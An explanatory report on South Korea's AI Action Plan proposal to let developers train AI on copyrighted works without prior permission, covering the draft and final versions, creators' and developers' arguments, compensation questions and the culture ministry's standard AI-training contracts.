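The National AI Strategy Committee's Korea AI Action Plan would let developers train without asking on works that have no market or no identifiable owner. They would still need permission to use news, books, music and other works that owners already sell. Ha's remarks on copyright are brief. The HyperCLOVA paper, which he co-authored at Naver, states that its data was legal, but that is a claim about existing law, not an opinion on whether to change it.

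Ha did not write the proposal from the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) either. Lim Mun-young was the committee's vice chair for both the December 2025 draft and the February 2026 final version. Ha, as presidential secretary, chaired the ministries' discussion of the draft, but the committee's summary does not record what anyone said there about copyright.

### The December draft

Item 32 of the plan deals with copyrighted works. *Korea's AI Action Plan*, a critical blog post by Stephens, quotes the draft as proposing "explicit exceptions under the Copyright Act" so that developers could collect and analyse web data "without legal uncertainty". The committee thought the fair use clause was too vague for this purpose and doubted that the culture ministry's guide to it, then in preparation, would remove the risk of lawsuits.

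Baek Eun-ok, a computer scientist at Hanyang University who heads the committee's data subcommittee, described the idea as a move from "permission first, use later" to "use first, settle later". Critics call it "use first, pay later". According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training*, Korean law had allowed use without prior permission only for a few purposes, such as educational materials. The committee was considering extending this to web content whose owners are hard to identify, and to works whose owners are known but have not opted out. As described, the change would have let a developer train on a newspaper's website unless the newspaper had posted a notice forbidding it.

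The proposal would require developers to pay owners afterwards, respect opt-outs and disclose the scope of their training data. The committee also considered safeguards to stop models from reproducing the original works. Stephens points out that the proposal offered little information on how to calculate or collect the payment.

### The creators' case

On 13 January 2026, 16 organisations representing writers, musicians, performers, choreographers, broadcasters and others rejected the plan in a joint statement. They called it "a declaration that the government is abandoning the sustainability of Korea's cultural industry" (Park, 2026, *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose 'use first, pay later' stance*). They objected mainly to the loss of control over works. The newspaper association had already argued that copyright rests on the owner's ability to decide in advance whether someone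 may use a work. A right to payment gives owners less than that, because an owner may object to the use at any price.

Creators also expected to be paid less. A representative of the Korea Music Copyright Association told Korea JoongAng Daily that creators would lose bargaining power if the law treated payments as compensation rather than usage fees. Suppose training on a publisher's archive would earn a developer 100 million won and cost the publisher 20 million won in lost sales. If the developer needs permission, the publisher can hold out for a price between those amounts and so get part of the gain. Once the developer has trained the model, the publisher can no longer bargain by withholding the archive. If the law then compensates only proven losses, the publisher gets 20 million won, minus the cost of collecting it. A generous statutory rate would avoid this problem, but item 32 does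 not contain one. The 16 groups warned that once unpaid or cheap use became normal, it might be impossible to restore meaningful payment.

The groups did not trust the opt-out either. Owners would have to post machine-readable notices, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that automated crawlers should not visit. The groups said that most individual creators could not realistically protect themselves this way. A novelist can ask her publisher to add the file to its site, but she has no control over a forum where readers have posted her chapters. A notice also does not remove her work from a collection that a developer has already made.

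The broadest argument is that free use will leave less new work worth training on. Kim Si-yeol, executive director of the Korean Publishers Association, asked who would want to produce good work if anyone could use it without permission. This prediction is more plausible for some kinds of work than for others. A music generator competes directly with people who write songs for advertisements, whereas a customer service chatbot trained on novels hardly competes with novelists.

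### The developers' case

Developers reply that asking everyone is impossible. Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, so it can cover a restaurant review or a blog post. In *AI 학습: AI 정책의 핵심 쟁점*, BSA, a trade association of software companies, argues that it is rarely clear who owns such material, how long its copyright lasts or what licence applies. One work can have several owners, and no one can identify the owners of "orphan works".

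HyperCLOVA's training data included 273.6 billion tokens of blogs, or about 274 million posts if the average post had 1,000 tokens. An employee who cleared the rights to one post every minute would need more than 2,000 years of full-time work. Naver could avoid most of this work because it runs a blogging service and can seek consent through its terms of use. A start-up cannot, so a strict permission rule would give Naver an advantage over smaller Korean competitors.

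Stephens responds that developers can license large amounts of good material from studios, publishers, broadcasters and record labels. For individual authors and artists, he suggests collective management organisations, which license many people's works together and distribute the fees. This is a good answer for books, news and songs, but a weaker one for the blog posts, because their authors seldom belong to such an organisation. The two sides are largely arguing about different kinds of work, and a rule that suits one kind could be bad for the other.

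Supporters of the proposal also say that Korea cannot wait. Baek said that legal uncertainty was keeping developers from using data at all. A committee official told Korea JoongAng Daily that copyright negotiations could take several more years to happen naturally in the market, and that foreign models had already been trained on virtually everything on the public internet. But foreign companies could also use a general exception, and Choi Sung-jai, a law professor at Sejong University, warned that they could profit from Korean content. He also questioned whether AI development has a public value comparable to education, for which the law already permits use before payment. An exception would help Korean developers catch up only if it gave them something their foreign rivals did not already have or could not also use.

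Some developers would go further than the committee and not pay at all. Like CCIA, BSA argues that training extracts patterns rather than an author's expression. It gives the example of the Korean word *sagwa*, which means both "apple" and "apology". With enough sentences, a model can identify which meaning a writer intended. BSA wants the law to permit such analysis of all material, with voluntary opt-outs, and its copyright recommendations do not include payment. If BSA is right that training does not extract expression, developers have little reason to accept "pay later".

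### The roundtable and the final text

The committee met ten organisations from both sides on 15 January, according to MLex's *South Korea AI council discusses AI-related copyright issues with stakeholders* (2026). The committee told them that "use first, pay later" would not apply to works with clear owners and established markets, such as news, books, music and video. For those works, the government would support deals the parties negotiated beforehand. Baek said the aim was to deal with online posts, works by unknown authors and fields without a collective management organisation.

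Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds* reported the two-hour discussion. Jung Jae-hong of the Korea Broadcasting Writers Association objected that fair use was becoming a pretext for taking assets from his vault. Song Young-woong, from the performers' rights association, was more flexible and asked for balanced legislation if the government introduced a text and data mining exception. On the other side, Choi Ji-young of the Korea Startup Forum wanted a quick compromise. But Cho Young-gi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that anyone would agree to a government formula for compensation, and said that small start-ups would struggle with the procedures. His doubt about the formula is awkward for the committee, because paying copyright holders after their work is used requires a formula more than bargaining with them beforehand does.

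The committee kept the distinction between works with and without a market in the final plan:

| Point | December 2025 draft | February 2026 final plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use without permission | Web content with no identifiable owner, or whose owner has not opted out | Works with no clear owner, and works without a market whose owner has not opted out |
| News, books, music, video | No separate rule in the committee's December explanation | Deals between owners and developers |
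| Copyright Act | Amendment by mid-2026 | Reform proposal by mid-2026, then a bill in the Assembly by the end of September |
| Separate AI law | By mid-2026, to let companies train on works, according to the creators' statement | By the end of 2026, for AI that serves the public interest |
| Payment | Compensation after use | Fees where a market exists, and revenue sharing later where none does |
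| Opt-out | Machine-readable notice | Machine-readable notice that is easy for owners to use |
| Transparency | Disclosure of the scope of training | Duties to keep training data and explain in outline what it contains |

The ministries must also secure "sufficient agreement" between AI companies and creators before they complete the reform proposal or the separate AI law. This gives creators something close to a veto, although the committee did not define how much agreement is sufficient. In the reasons for item 32, 국가인공지능전략위원회 still called it ultimately desirable for the Copyright Act to include an exception for collecting and analysing web data to develop AI models. It also acknowledged that such exceptions have drawn criticism abroad since generative AI spread.

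Publishers gained most from the revision, but two parts of it could still cause them trouble. One is the test of whether a market exists. The committee placed news and books among works with an established market, yet wrote in the same item that Korea's market for works as AI data is underdeveloped. It seems to have called the market established because owners already sell these works for other purposes. For works with no market, the committee hopes later revenue sharing will create one. Stephens expects the reverse, because a developer that may use a work without asking has little reason to negotiate a licence. His argument is persuasive unless the law makes payment compulsory and sets a deadline for it.

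The other is the special treatment of AI that serves the public interest. The committee's example is the national foundation model project. Unlike the rules on markets, which depend on the work, this one depends on the developer. The committee did not specify whether a team in the project would have to buy a licence to train on newspaper articles, which belong to an established market, or could rely on fair use. The answer matters a great deal to publishers because Naver Cloud has been one of the project's teams.

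### The promised amendment

At the roundtable, the culture ministry planned to prepare the Copyright Act amendment by the end of June 2026. A month later, the final plan called for a reform proposal by that date and gave the ministry until the end of September to get a bill to the Assembly. Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* reported that Lim and the culture and science ministers agreed on 26 February to work together on regulatory improvements.

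In a letter to Lim and the lawmaker Kim Dong-ah dated 14 May, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026), rights holders were still asking the government not to introduce new exceptions to a copyright system they considered to be working well. On 24 October, the columnist Cheon Young-cheol wrote in the Busan Ilbo, in *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란*, that there was still no clear standard on whether a company that buys books and scans them for training must pay the copyright owners extra. The amendment was meant to remove that kind of uncertainty.

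Ha was out of government when the June deadline passed, and had been vice chair for a month by the September deadline. In his interview with 최 and 안, he said the committee had not made enough progress on urgent tasks during a gap in leadership. He did not mention copyright as one of them.

### Ha's answer in August 2026

On 25 August, six days before he became vice chair, Ha urged publishers in a lecture to move beyond paper books, according to the newspaper Edaily. On his first day in office, a reporter asked him how he would secure copyrighted content for AI. Ha said the government should have various measures to promote the use of data whose rights are clear. He described licensing and revenue sharing as one way for creators and copyright owners to benefit from AI's growth, and said publishers and other content companies should work with technology companies to become "knowledge platforms".

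This is close to the final plan's approach to news and books. However, Ha presented licensing as an option and did not commit to requiring a licence in every case. In that answer he neither endorsed nor rejected "use first, pay later", and did not mention opt-outs or a copyright exception.

He also did not explain what a knowledge platform is. A publisher might sell a service that answers readers' questions from its own books, or charge developers for access to its catalogue. Either would bring in income that sales of single copies cannot. Cheon reports that since early 2026 American and British companies have asked Kyobo Book Centre, a large Korean bookseller, to sell them one copy each of a great many titles. Kyobo refused because it suspected the buyers might use the books for AI training. If the companies had bought and scanned the books, the publishers might have earned no more than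 the cover price. A licence would let a publisher charge separately for training, but only if developers could not lawfully train on a book just by buying one copy.

### Missing owners, past training and prices

Ha's answer begins with data whose rights are clear. This leaves out orphan works, which are the hardest to license because their owners cannot be found. In its notes to item 32, the committee suggests paying creators through revenue sharing, funds or vouchers. A fund could hold money for orphan works until their owners come forward, but most people who wrote old forum posts never will. The government would then have to decide whether to return the money to developers, give it to other creators or spend it on something else. Developers might reasonably ask why they should pay for works that nobody claims, and the committee has given no answer.

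A new licence covers future use, and item 32 has no rule for works that developers have already copied for training. Anthropic's settlement with authors in the United States is one way to deal with past copying. The authors alleged that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated digital books. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars for about 480,000 works, or roughly 3,100 dollars each, and an American court gave final approval in July 2026. Cheon found that the list of works included 21 titles by Korean authors, three of them by the Nobel laureate Han Kang. But the settlement resolved a dispute over pirated copies, so the sum is a poor guide to the price of a licence. It also pays nothing for Korean works that are not on the list. In October, Korean publishers began collecting signatures for an appeal for fair compensation.

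Even for works with known owners and willing sellers, someone has to set the price. The parties to a licence can agree on a sum before training. Revenue sharing is harder, because a chatbot's subscription income does not come from any particular article. The simplest method would be to divide a fund according to how much of the training text each group supplied. If Naver had put 10 billion won into such a fund for HyperCLOVA, news publishers would have received about 1.3 billion won for their 13% of the tokens, and bloggers about 4.9 billion. Publishers would object that a checked news report is worth more than the same length of blog text. Weighting the shares by quality would meet that objection, but someone would have to judge the quality, and each group would have a financial reason to dispute the result. Ha did not say whether the parties, a collective management organisation or the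 government should decide.

### The standard contract

The culture ministry has made more visible progress on contracts than on the exception. It already publishes four standard contracts for licensing and transferring copyright, but these do not adequately cover AI training. In May 2026 it commissioned the law firm Shin & Kim to draft new ones after hearing from rights holders, AI developers and data traders. 이선민 (2026), in *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련*, reports two drafts, one that licenses a work for AI training and one that transfers the copyright for that purpose. An author who signs the license keeps the copyright, so the choice of contract could matter as much as the fee.

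Stephens dismisses such templates as heavy-handed intervention that would stifle voluntary licensing. This seems too harsh if the parties remain free to change the terms or use their own. A small publisher and a start-up could save on legal fees by starting from a text that both industries had reviewed. The templates might also help with the problem in item 32, where the committee said that owners often refuse to sell works for training because it is unclear who holds the rights. A television drama, for example, involves a broadcaster, writers, performers and musicians, and their old contracts may not mention AI. The committee therefore asked the ministry to add clauses on AI training by the end of 2026 to the ordinary contracts for publishing, broadcasting and setting exams.

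The Action Plan required the new contracts by the end of September, but the ministry did not publish the drafts until 23 November. It scheduled a public hearing for 26 November and plans to revise the drafts based on the comments, then adopt the final versions by the end of the year.
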